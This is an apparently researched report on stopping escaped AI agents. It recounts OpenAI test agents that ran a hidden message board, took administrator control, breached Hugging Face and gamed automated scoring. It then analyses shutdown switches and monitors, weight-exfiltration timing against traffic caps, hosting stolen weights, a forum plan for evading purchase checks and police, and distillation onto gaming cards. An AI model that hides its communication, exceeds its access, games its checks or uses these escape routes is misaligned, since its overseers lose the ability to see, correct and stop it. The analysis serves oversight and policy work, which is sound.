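OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On June 27, responders correctly traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. They wiped and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later with much the same models. The agents had a new message board running by the end of the following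 day. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not realize that the agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen it in May.

OpenAI had the central switch throughout, but a switch is of little use to people who don't know they need it. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running that software on these tests. It found many attempts by the agents to fool the automated scoring but little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. An agent that tried to hide from people could probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

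### Shutdown procedures since the incident

OpenAI's main change to its procedures is that staff must justify continuing an activity after a serious security alarm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the inference it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Axios describes this rule as OpenAI's emergency brake. Under it, the on-call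 staff of June 27 would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

The two half-hours add up, so an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause even if everyone follows the procedure. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a large improvement on learning about it a week later. But the agents had been on the Internet for about three days by the time of the breach, so the page may still have come after they got out. OpenAI also tuned its monitors with hindsight, using the kinds of behavior that its investigation had found.

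The procedures faced a real test on September 20, when a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. In response, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

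In November the company announced a central switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how the switch works. Every research job needs permission before the model generates anything for it. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. The delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the models that serve customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

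With a switch that fast, nearly all the remaining delay comes from detection and human judgment. Anthropic's published figures suggest that there is much room for error. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught only eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed half of them every time. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

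Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" to companies that run agents on their own business systems. It can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. This cuts the agent off from the systems it acts on, much as Hugging Face did on July 13. Like the kill switch, government plans for shutting AI down depend on someone noticing the problem in time, though they work on a larger scale.

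### How long it takes to send the weights out

Control Room can refuse requests only from jobs that need its permission. If someone copied the weights to a computer outside OpenAI, the copy could run without that permission. The best time to stop the model is therefore before its weights leave OpenAI. Larger weights give defenders more time because they take longer to send. At 1 gigabit per second, sending 500 gigabytes (4,000 gigabits) would take about 67 minutes.

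| Size of the weights | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gigabytes (8 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 5 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds | under a second |
| 500 gigabytes (a trillion parameters at 4 bits) | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |

If defenders took an hour to read the alerts and decide what to do, an intruder with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send nearly all of a 500-gigabyte file, but less than a tenth of a 5-terabyte file. Stopping the transfer even near the end can still defeat the theft, because an incomplete set of weights is not a working model. But a small model would be gone before anyone had read the alert, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send even the 5-terabyte file within half an hour. An intruder could also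 shrink the weights first by quantizing them.

The agents in July moved much smaller files. The largest one for which OpenAI gives a size was a 731-megabyte dataset, and 500 gigabytes is nearly 700 times as much. An intruder could make a transfer that large less noticeable by sending the data slowly. The agents had Internet access for more than eleven days before OpenAI stopped them. In that time, 500 gigabytes could have been sent at an average of about 4 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream, and five terabytes at about 42 megabits per second. A model's size therefore helps protect it only if someone monitors the total amount of data leaving the data center as well as the transfer speed.

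A cap on outbound traffic makes the most of the defender's advantage, and it need not interfere much with a model that only writes text. A token is about four bytes, so a cluster writing 100,000 tokens per second sends about 400 kilobytes per second, before overhead. At that rate, sending 500 gigabytes would take about two weeks. Images, video and large software projects need much more bandwidth, which makes a tight cap harder to impose on the agents that do the most useful work.

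OpenAI has described its network limits in general terms. Its research clusters may now send data only to a short list of approved destinations, and high-risk jobs may not reach the Internet even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Separate firewalls enforce these rules, so a job that takes over one machine should not be able to open a new route. OpenAI also runs software that checks the approved connections for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. It has not published how much data may leave per hour or per day, which would determine how long it takes to copy a model out. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a 500-gigabyte model would take five days and a 5-terabyte model would take fifty.

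## Trillion-parameter models on a single server

A cap on outbound traffic can delay the theft of a model's weights, but an agent that gets its weights out still needs a machine to run them on. The large open-weight models of 2026 are a good guide to its size. Some have a trillion parameters or more and run on one server with eight accelerators. Cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour.

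### Fitting the weights into memory

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the French company had put its largest model on Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists versions of 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1.06 terabytes at 8 bits and 610 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version is larger than the 525 gigabytes its parameters would take up at 4 bits each because the file also holds scale factors and Mistral left some layers at 8 bits.

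A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, such as H100s, has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with exactly a trillion parameters would take 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, leaving 140 for caches and software. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes 610 gigabytes, which would leave less than 4 on each accelerator. Digital Matters cites guides that verify this version, and the smallest server they verify it on has eight B200s and 1,440 gigabytes.

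An operator who had only H100s could compress the model further. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, lists a 3-bit version of 493 gigabytes. Its top choice for the next token matches the original model's 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a 4-bit version of 605 gigabytes. Many of the mismatches are probably harmless differences in wording, though a bad one has more chances to derail an agent that works for days. A 1-bit version of 233 gigabytes would fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, but its top choice differs from the original's almost 10% of the time.

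Older servers can run models nearly as large. Mistral's previous flagship, which has 675 billion parameters, runs at 4 bits on one server of H100s or even older A100s, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Red Hat's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* gives the command that splits it over eight accelerators. With the newest chips, an operator may need fewer than eight. The developers of vLLM (2026), a widely used program for running models, fitted a large DeepSeek model at 4 bits onto two B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Each B300 processed about 3,000 tokens per second on a workload that mixed reading and writing.

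Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is nearly three times as large as Mistral Large 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and explains that the later stages of training used 4-bit weights so that the model would learn to work with the rounding. At 4 bits each plus scale factors, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. The table shows how many eight-accelerator servers are needed to hold each model's weights alone.

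| Weights | H100s (640 GB) | H200s (1,128 GB) | B200s (1,440 GB) | B300s (2,100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits (610 GB) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits (1,060 GB) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits (about 1,500 GB) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits (5,000 GB) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In practice, an operator would need another server when a model barely fits on one. For example, the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 fits on eight H200s with less than 70 gigabytes of memory to spare, but the setup in the vLLM guide uses two servers.

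### How close these models are to the frontier

Moonshot AI published a comparison in July that puts Kimi K3 close to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether an agent can do real jobs through a command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. The gap was wider on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test (67.5 against 73.0), and wider still on CritPt, a test of research-level physics (23.4 against 32.3). Moonshot released the weights on July 27, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, two weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

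This is some evidence that a model able to take part in such an attack can run on one to three servers. It isn't conclusive, because most of the activity in July came from OpenAI's unreleased research model, and these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model breaks into companies. OpenAI also doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't work out how many servers a stolen copy would need.

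Mistral Large 4 is easier to run but weaker. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, notes that it came tenth of 23 models in one comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind the leading Chinese open models. Mistral itself published a blind test of coding answers in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 78% of the time. The model's strength is security work, and it scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and patch software vulnerabilities. Attackers also find and reproduce vulnerabilities.

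Mistral trained the model to refuse malicious requests, and it refused 96.6% of them in the company's tests. But Maier points out that anyone who has the weights can remove this training. The developer's safeguards may therefore not limit a rogue agent at all, although its hardware still limits how fast it works.

### Why the whole model has to stay in memory

Both models use the mixture-of-experts design. In Mistral Large 4, most layers contain 128 "experts", blocks of parameters that do the same kind of computation with different numbers. A small component called a router selects four of the 128 for each token. Every token also goes through one further expert and the parts of the layer that relate it to earlier text.

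Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter it uses, so a token takes about 98 billion operations. A conventional ("dense") model of the same size would need 2.1 trillion, or 21 times as many.

Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory the model needs, because the router chooses again for every token in every layer. An expert that isn't used for one token may be needed for the next, a few milliseconds later. If it were stored on a disk, the accelerators would have to wait for it to load.

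The published figures also show how much data the accelerators read per token. If each token uses four of the 128 experts and all of the other parameters, the experts must hold about 1,033 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 17 billion. At 4 bits per parameter plus scale factors, the four chosen experts take up about 18 gigabytes across all layers. The other parameters take up 17 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the accelerators read about 35 gigabytes per token.

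Eight H100s can together read 26,800 gigabytes per second from memory, which limits output for one user to about 770 tokens per second. The limit for a dense model of the same size would be about 45. Real speeds are well below these limits because the accelerators have to exchange results at every layer, but the mixture-of-experts design still makes a trillion-parameter model fast enough to be useful on one server.

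### Why large clusters are still better for serving many users

With a dense model, 32 requests can share a single pass through the weights, which cuts the data read per token by a factor of 32. Sharing works less well in a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests need different experts. If the router spread its choices evenly and independently, Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits would read roughly these amounts:

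| Requests at once | Share of experts in use | Data read per pass (GB) | Data read per token (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 35 | 35 |
| 32 | 64% | 390 | 12 |
| 100 | 96% | 570 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 600 | 0.6 |

Serving 32 requests at once instead of one reduces memory reads per token by only about two thirds. Larger savings require hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests, each with its own cache. Mistral Large 4 leaves almost no room for caches on a server with eight H100s. In a large cluster, an operator can put a few experts on each accelerator and use the remaining memory for caches, so that every expert stays busy.

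SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators. The model seems able to run on fewer, since its page on Dell's version of Hugging Face lists a B300 server as compatible.

Most companies would do better to buy tokens from Mistral than to rent a single server and run the model themselves. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-accelerator server would have to generate about 17,000 tokens per second, day and night, to be worth the rent. That implies a rent of nearly $130 an hour, or about $93,000 a month.

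A rogue agent might still accept a high cost per token to run on a server that nobody else can switch off remotely, because Mistral could close its account at any moment. But it would need the money, and competing AI companies would get far more work out of every accelerator. Large clusters therefore matter most if the danger is a rogue agent that outpaces everyone else, and much less if a few dozen copies could do serious harm.

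### Could people stop rogue agents from renting servers?

In a 2024 online forum debate about how worried to be about AI agents that could copy themselves and pay for their own computing, one skeptic thought it would be hard to stop such agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing. The skeptic also argued that an agent would be easier to detect the more copies it ran, and that it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading labs were improving their models, with far less hardware.

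Another participant doubted that anyone could lock down the legitimate market, since that would mean controlling who buys or rents every server with eight H100s. The strongest evidence in the debate was one commenter's account of renting three such servers the week before without a "know your customer" check, in which the seller confirms the buyer's identity.

One commenter made the most detailed case that the agents could succeed. An agent could get accelerators by recruiting people to buy them in shops, having online orders delivered to intermediaries, or setting up a fake AI startup. It could house them with a data-center landlord who asks few questions, or in an ordinary office building if governments tightened the rules. To survive the police, it could split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security and operations, and the commenter noted that insurgent groups and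 hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate. None of this seemed to require superhuman ability, and a few countries with lax rules would be enough to keep the hardware available.

The person who made this case conceded that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the supply of accelerators, and that the agents' position would get worse as governments tracked new chips more carefully. The agents were unlikely ever to control as much as 5% of the total supply. The person argued only that shutting them down completely would be hard, even with a serious international effort.

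The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the skeptic was mostly asking whether rogue agents could compete with AI companies, while the others were asking whether the agents could survive. Rogue agents could survive without being able to compete. A hundredth of one percent of the world's AI computing capacity is about 3,600 H100-equivalents, or 450 servers with eight H100s each, and each server could hold a trillion-parameter model.

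Events since 2024 favor the pessimists' view that a rogue agent could get hardware. Determined buyers have evaded controls by smuggling accelerators into China, though they had human organizations behind them, which an agent would have to recruit or imitate. Customer checks also have a gap that the debate hardly addressed. When OpenAI's agents worked from a Modal customer's test environment in July, anyone checking who was paying would have found a genuine customer.

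Checks could still help by making each new server harder to get and by leaving records that help investigators trace an agent's other purchases. They work best against an agent that needs many servers, since it has to pass the check many times.

### The five-terabyte example

The participant who doubted that the market could be locked down also guessed that a future frontier model would take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which means 10 trillion parameters. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would need eight servers, with only 120 gigabytes left for everything else. The participant's estimate of eight to twelve servers allows for that.

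The servers would not need the special high-speed links of an AI cluster. An operator can give each server a block of consecutive layers, and each server sends its result for a token to the next as a short list of numbers. A single reply is slow because each token has to pass through every server in turn, but the servers can work on many replies at once.

Another participant checked whether an ordinary data-center connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry the traffic. The estimate assumed a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, spread over 20 servers, with a quarter of its parameters active for each token:

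- The list of numbers for one token takes about 32 kilobytes, so the connection can carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second. Allowing for inefficiency, the participant halved this to 15,000.
- Each server does about 250 billion operations per token (2 × 10 trillion ÷ 4 ÷ 20). At 15,000 tokens per second, that is 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, or 20% to 25% of what eight H100s can do.

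The participant judged the connection borderline but probably good enough, and warned that it would leave more hardware idle if the model used a smaller share of its parameters. Recent models do use a smaller share, with Mistral Large 4 under 5% and Kimi K3 under 4%. Idle accelerators waste a company's money, but an agent whose only goal is to keep working could tolerate them, because 15,000 tokens per second would still support hundreds of copies writing at 30 tokens per second each.

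The eight servers don't have to be next to each other, which matters for isolation. An agent could rent them from several companies under several names, so no company would see more than one or two. This would make the model harder to find but easier to interrupt, because losing any one server would stop it until the agent found a replacement.

### Registering small clusters

Renting servers anonymously would be harder if governments knew where the AI chips were. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favors halting dangerous AI development, published a list of what a halt would require. In it, Barnett and colleagues propose that governments track chip shipments, concentrate AI hardware in a small number of registered data centers, and send inspectors to check the chips against the inventory. They also want authorities to monitor how the chips are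 used, or to be able to shut them off.

They judge that governments could start some of this now. They see no technical hurdles to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers, but expect that moving the hardware into registered sites would take significant effort. Chips that report their own location would be the best defense against smuggling and fake startups, but they do not yet exist even as working prototypes.

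The institute's draft treaty reportedly sets the threshold for registration at 16 H100-equivalents, which is extremely low by the standards of the AI industry, where the largest site has about 1.5 million. Even so, a server with eight H100s is only at half the threshold. A server with eight B200s or B300s would have to be registered, because each of those chips does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, bringing the total to about 18.

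The unit counts arithmetic but not memory. H200s do the same amount of arithmetic as H100s, so eight of them also count as 8 H100s, but together they have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H200s is at half the threshold and could run Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits with about 500 gigabytes left for caches. Two B300s, enough for the DeepSeek model, count as less than 5 H100s. A threshold meant to catch inference would have to be set in gigabytes of fast memory as well as in arithmetic, and it would have to be low enough to cover a single server.

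The 16-unit threshold works much better against the five-terabyte model. Eight H100 servers count as 64 units, five H200 servers as 40 and three B300 servers as about 54. An agent could try to stay below the threshold by spreading the servers out, unless the rule also covered machines that work together over an ordinary network.

### Halting training and stopping an existing model

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents makes more sense as a limit on training models than on running them. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia accelerators of the same generation as the B200, or roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about 95 years to do the same training, but a cluster well below that threshold can run the finished model.

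Better training methods will shorten the 95 years, and someone could link many small clusters together. But the gap is still wide enough that a government could plausibly halt the training of new frontier models while failing to find a single copy of an existing one.

Barnett and colleagues similarly distinguish the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference. They add a category for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. They write that once dangerous systems exist, governments would have to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training would be less relevant.

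Some measures on their list help with only one of these problems. Chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently would make a halt on training easier to enforce, but a rogue agent could still run on them. A moratorium on making new AI chips would slow the growth of the largest clusters without removing any servers already in use. Models that run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights hard to use, but they wouldn't prevent any training. The paper rates that technology as far from ready, and it wouldn't affect the ordinary weights that companies have already published.

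Post-training takes more computing power than running a model but less than training one from scratch. Mistral reports that about three weeks of post-training raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. An agent with a modest cluster might be able to improve itself this way even if it could never train a new model from scratch.

A halt on training would prevent stronger rogue agents from appearing and deny an existing one the hardware to train a successor. But one concern raised in the 2024 debate was that labs that obeyed a halt would stop improving their models, while an escaped agent would not have to. The skeptic thought that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to throttle the agents. Another participant accepted that throttling would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful escaped AI systems might still make a serious slowdown 20% less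 likely to work. Throttling is plausible for agents that need eight servers, or even one, but it becomes much harder if a useful model fits on hardware that no registration rule would cover.

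## Distilled and quantized models on one gaming graphics card

A single gaming graphics card is far below any threshold that governments have considered for registering AI hardware. Shops sell these cards, and they have what inference needs most, a modest amount of very fast memory. If a dangerous agent can run on one, cutting off data centers will not stop it. The strongest evidence that this could happen comes from measurements of how quickly small open-weight models catch up with frontier models.

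### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models able to run on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, performed as well as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory and sold for under $2,500.

The researchers first estimated the largest model that would fit on the card. They assumed 4-bit weights, which take 0.54 bytes per parameter including scale factors, plus about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 gigabytes for other software. The limit was about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion for its 24-gigabyte predecessor, the RTX 4090. They then collected test scores for the strongest open models under the limit, fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models of any kind, and averaged the time between the two lines.

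| Measure | What it is | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 had scored 75%.

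The four measures overlap, because the Intelligence Index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with that warning, the lag was longest on LM Arena, where users bring their own questions. But small models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. None of the four measures tested whether a model could work for hours on one task, as a rogue agent would have to.

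### The gap in 2026

Two sets of scores lead to different conclusions about what has happened since. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single scale. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 to pair small models with the frontier models that had reached about the same level.

| Small model | Released | Score | Earlier frontier model | Released | Lag |
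|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (15 billion parameters) | December 2024 | 131.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | June 2024 | 6 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | June 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini (136.6) | September 2024 | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1 (142.7) | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | March 2025 | 12 months |

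By this measure, the lag has grown from about 6 months to between 12 and 15. But the trend is based on a handful of models whose scores have wide error margins. The 90% confidence interval for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B runs from 142 to 148, which matches the frontier's scores from December 2024 to the summer of 2025. Epoch AI also mainly tests frontier models, so it may have missed some of the best small ones.

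The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a shorter lag. According to its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting by April, eight months after GPT-5 came out. In August a newer version, Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model released a month earlier, and came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Luna was the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. On Epoch AI's scale it was level with GPT-5.3 Codex, the leader in February, which would put Qwen3.8-27B about six months behind the frontier, though this estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes.

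Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring near the maximum, and gave more weight to private tests, which developers cannot train for. After another revision that month, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.6 Luna at 38 and the leading models at 53. Version 5.0 draws half its score from office work and coding, as Raschka explains. Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on the current version, well above the median of 11 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Its earlier score of 52 was on a different scale, so the drop does not mean the model got worse or fell further behind.

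The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they had trailed it by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On the same index, the models that fit on a gaming card are therefore another 8 to 11 months behind the best open models, which need a server.

How soon one card will run models as capable as those on today's servers depends on which index is right. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run the equivalent of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, in roughly 18 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8-27B was already within a point of GLM-5.2 in August. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 led the best small model in the table by seven points, a gap of about half a year at the frontier's recent pace of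 14 points a year.

### How distillation works and what it loses

Quantization alone cannot fit a frontier model onto a gaming card. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory has room for only about a quarter of a bit per parameter of a trillion-parameter model, and even the 1-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up 233 gigabytes. To run on a gaming card, a large model that escaped from a data center would have to train a smaller successor, and distillation is the cheapest known way to do that.

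The usual method has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as science questions, programming tasks or situations that an agent might meet.
2. The larger model (the "teacher") writes out its reasoning and answer for each prompt, including any commands it would run.
3. Software throws out the failures it can detect, for example by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one.
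4. Training adjusts the parameters of the smaller model (the "student") so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote.

A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use those as well. At each position in the text, training then reduces the quantity

**−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)**

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. The quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance and "therefore" 30%. The written text contains only one of the two words, while the probabilities tell the student that both are reasonable. The student therefore learns more from each token. This version usually requires the teacher's weights, because companies reveal few of these probabilities to customers.

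In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model by training a much smaller existing model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own version of the same Qwen model scored 47%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowing facts, the distilled model led by only 74% to 70%. This suggests that the smaller model learned R1's way of reasoning more readily than its knowledge.

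A small group could do distillation on this scale. At 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples would total 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 27-billion-parameter student would need about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in a little over two days. Generating the examples with the teacher would take between four and five days at 10,000 tokens per second. An agent that controlled a few rented servers for two weeks could plausibly produce a small successor. It would need a good small model to start from, but many have been published.

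The main loss is knowledge. Artificial Analysis measures this with the AA-Omniscience test, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones, and does not penalize declining to answer. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. Longer reasoning does not close this gap, because a model cannot work out an obscure fact that its weights do not contain.

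An agent with Internet access can look up much of the information it lacks. But searching takes time and leaves traces, and a negative score means that the model often gives a wrong answer when it should search. Missing knowledge would limit the agent most in fields where the useful details are not online, or where it has to notice something odd before it can work out what to search for.

### How quantization works and what it loses

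Quantization software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64. For each group, it finds the largest weight and sets a step size so that a few evenly spaced values cover the group's range. If the largest weight is 0.42 and there are seven steps on either side of zero, each step is 0.06. A weight of 0.20 is 3.33 steps from zero, so the software stores 3, which the computer later converts back to 0.18. No weight in the group is off by more than half a step, or 0.03.

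One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of the others in its group. If the largest were 4.2 instead of 0.42, each step would be 0.6, and the weight of 0.20 would round to zero. Smaller groups confine this error to fewer weights but require storing more scale factors. Better methods also adjust the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error.

At 4 bits, the loss is usually small, as it was for Mistral Large 4. Small models generally have less redundancy than large ones, so the same compression may degrade them more. Epoch AI's 2025 study assumed 4-bit weights when deciding which models would fit, but it took its scores from published tests, which developers and testing firms often run at higher precision, so it didn't measure this loss. The real lag on a gaming card is probably a little longer for that reason too.

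### A worked example with 27 billion parameters

At 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes (27 billion × 4 ÷ 8), or 14.6 with scale factors. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads 1,792 gigabytes per second. It can therefore generate at most about 133 tokens per second counting the weights alone (1,792 ÷ 13.5), or 123 with the scale factors.

An agent also needs working memory, which was a serious limit when Epoch AI did its study. Epoch noted that reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, and that a cache of that length would take about 16 gigabytes, leaving too little room for a 40-billion-parameter model. Newer designs have mostly removed this problem. Alibaba's Qwen team says that only 16 of the 64 layers in its Qwen3.8-27B model keep an ordinary cache. The other 48 compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. This summary cannot preserve every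 detail, which is presumably why the designers kept some ordinary layers.

Each of the 16 layers has four key-value heads of size 256, so at 8 bits per value the cache takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 bytes, or about 33 kilobytes, per token. The table adds 2 gigabytes for other software, as Epoch AI did.

| Length of text (tokens) | Cache (GB) | Total memory (GB) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
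| 8,000 | 0.3 | 17 | 121 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 20 | 100 |
| 262,144 (the model's normal limit) | 8.6 | 25 | 77 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.8 | 49 | does not fit |

A card can therefore hold the model's full normal working memory with space left over. It could also run four agents at once, each with 100,000 tokens, because they would share every pass through the weights. Together they could generate at most about 260 tokens per second.

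These speeds are fast enough for real work. Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.8-27B at 64 tokens per second on commercial services, about half the card's ceiling for short texts. At that speed the model took nearly 29 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, which implies about 110,000 tokens per task. Someone with a gaming card could expect similar times if the software reached half the ceiling. The card might exceed the ceiling, because Qwen trained the model to predict several tokens ahead, and one pass through the weights can check several predictions.

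Mixture-of-experts models run faster still. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B takes up about 19 gigabytes but uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it can generate at most about 1,100 tokens per second. These models are somewhat less capable, however. In the previous generation, the model with this design scored 37 on the Intelligence Index in April, five points below Qwen3.5 27B.

### Are small models worse at long tasks?

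The 2026 results only partly support the expectation that small models do well on exam questions but poorly on long jobs. The table shows scores that Qwen published for its own model and for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released six months earlier.

| Test | Type of task | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many fields | 30.8 | 40.0 |
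| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs through a command line | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole software project | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing real software | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 84.3 | 72.7 |

The small model scored lower on both sets of questions but higher on two of the four agentic tests. Artificial Analysis had found a similar pattern in April, when Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort on agentic work (55 to 46) but scored much lower on knowledge. Its results are independent, so Alibaba's testing alone doesn't explain the pattern.

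Alibaba's figures still call for some caution. The Opus score on SWE-bench Pro is Anthropic's official one, while Qwen tested the other models after correcting faulty tasks. The cloud company Qubrid cites VentureBeat's warning that differences in the test setups make the numbers a poor basis for deciding which model is best.

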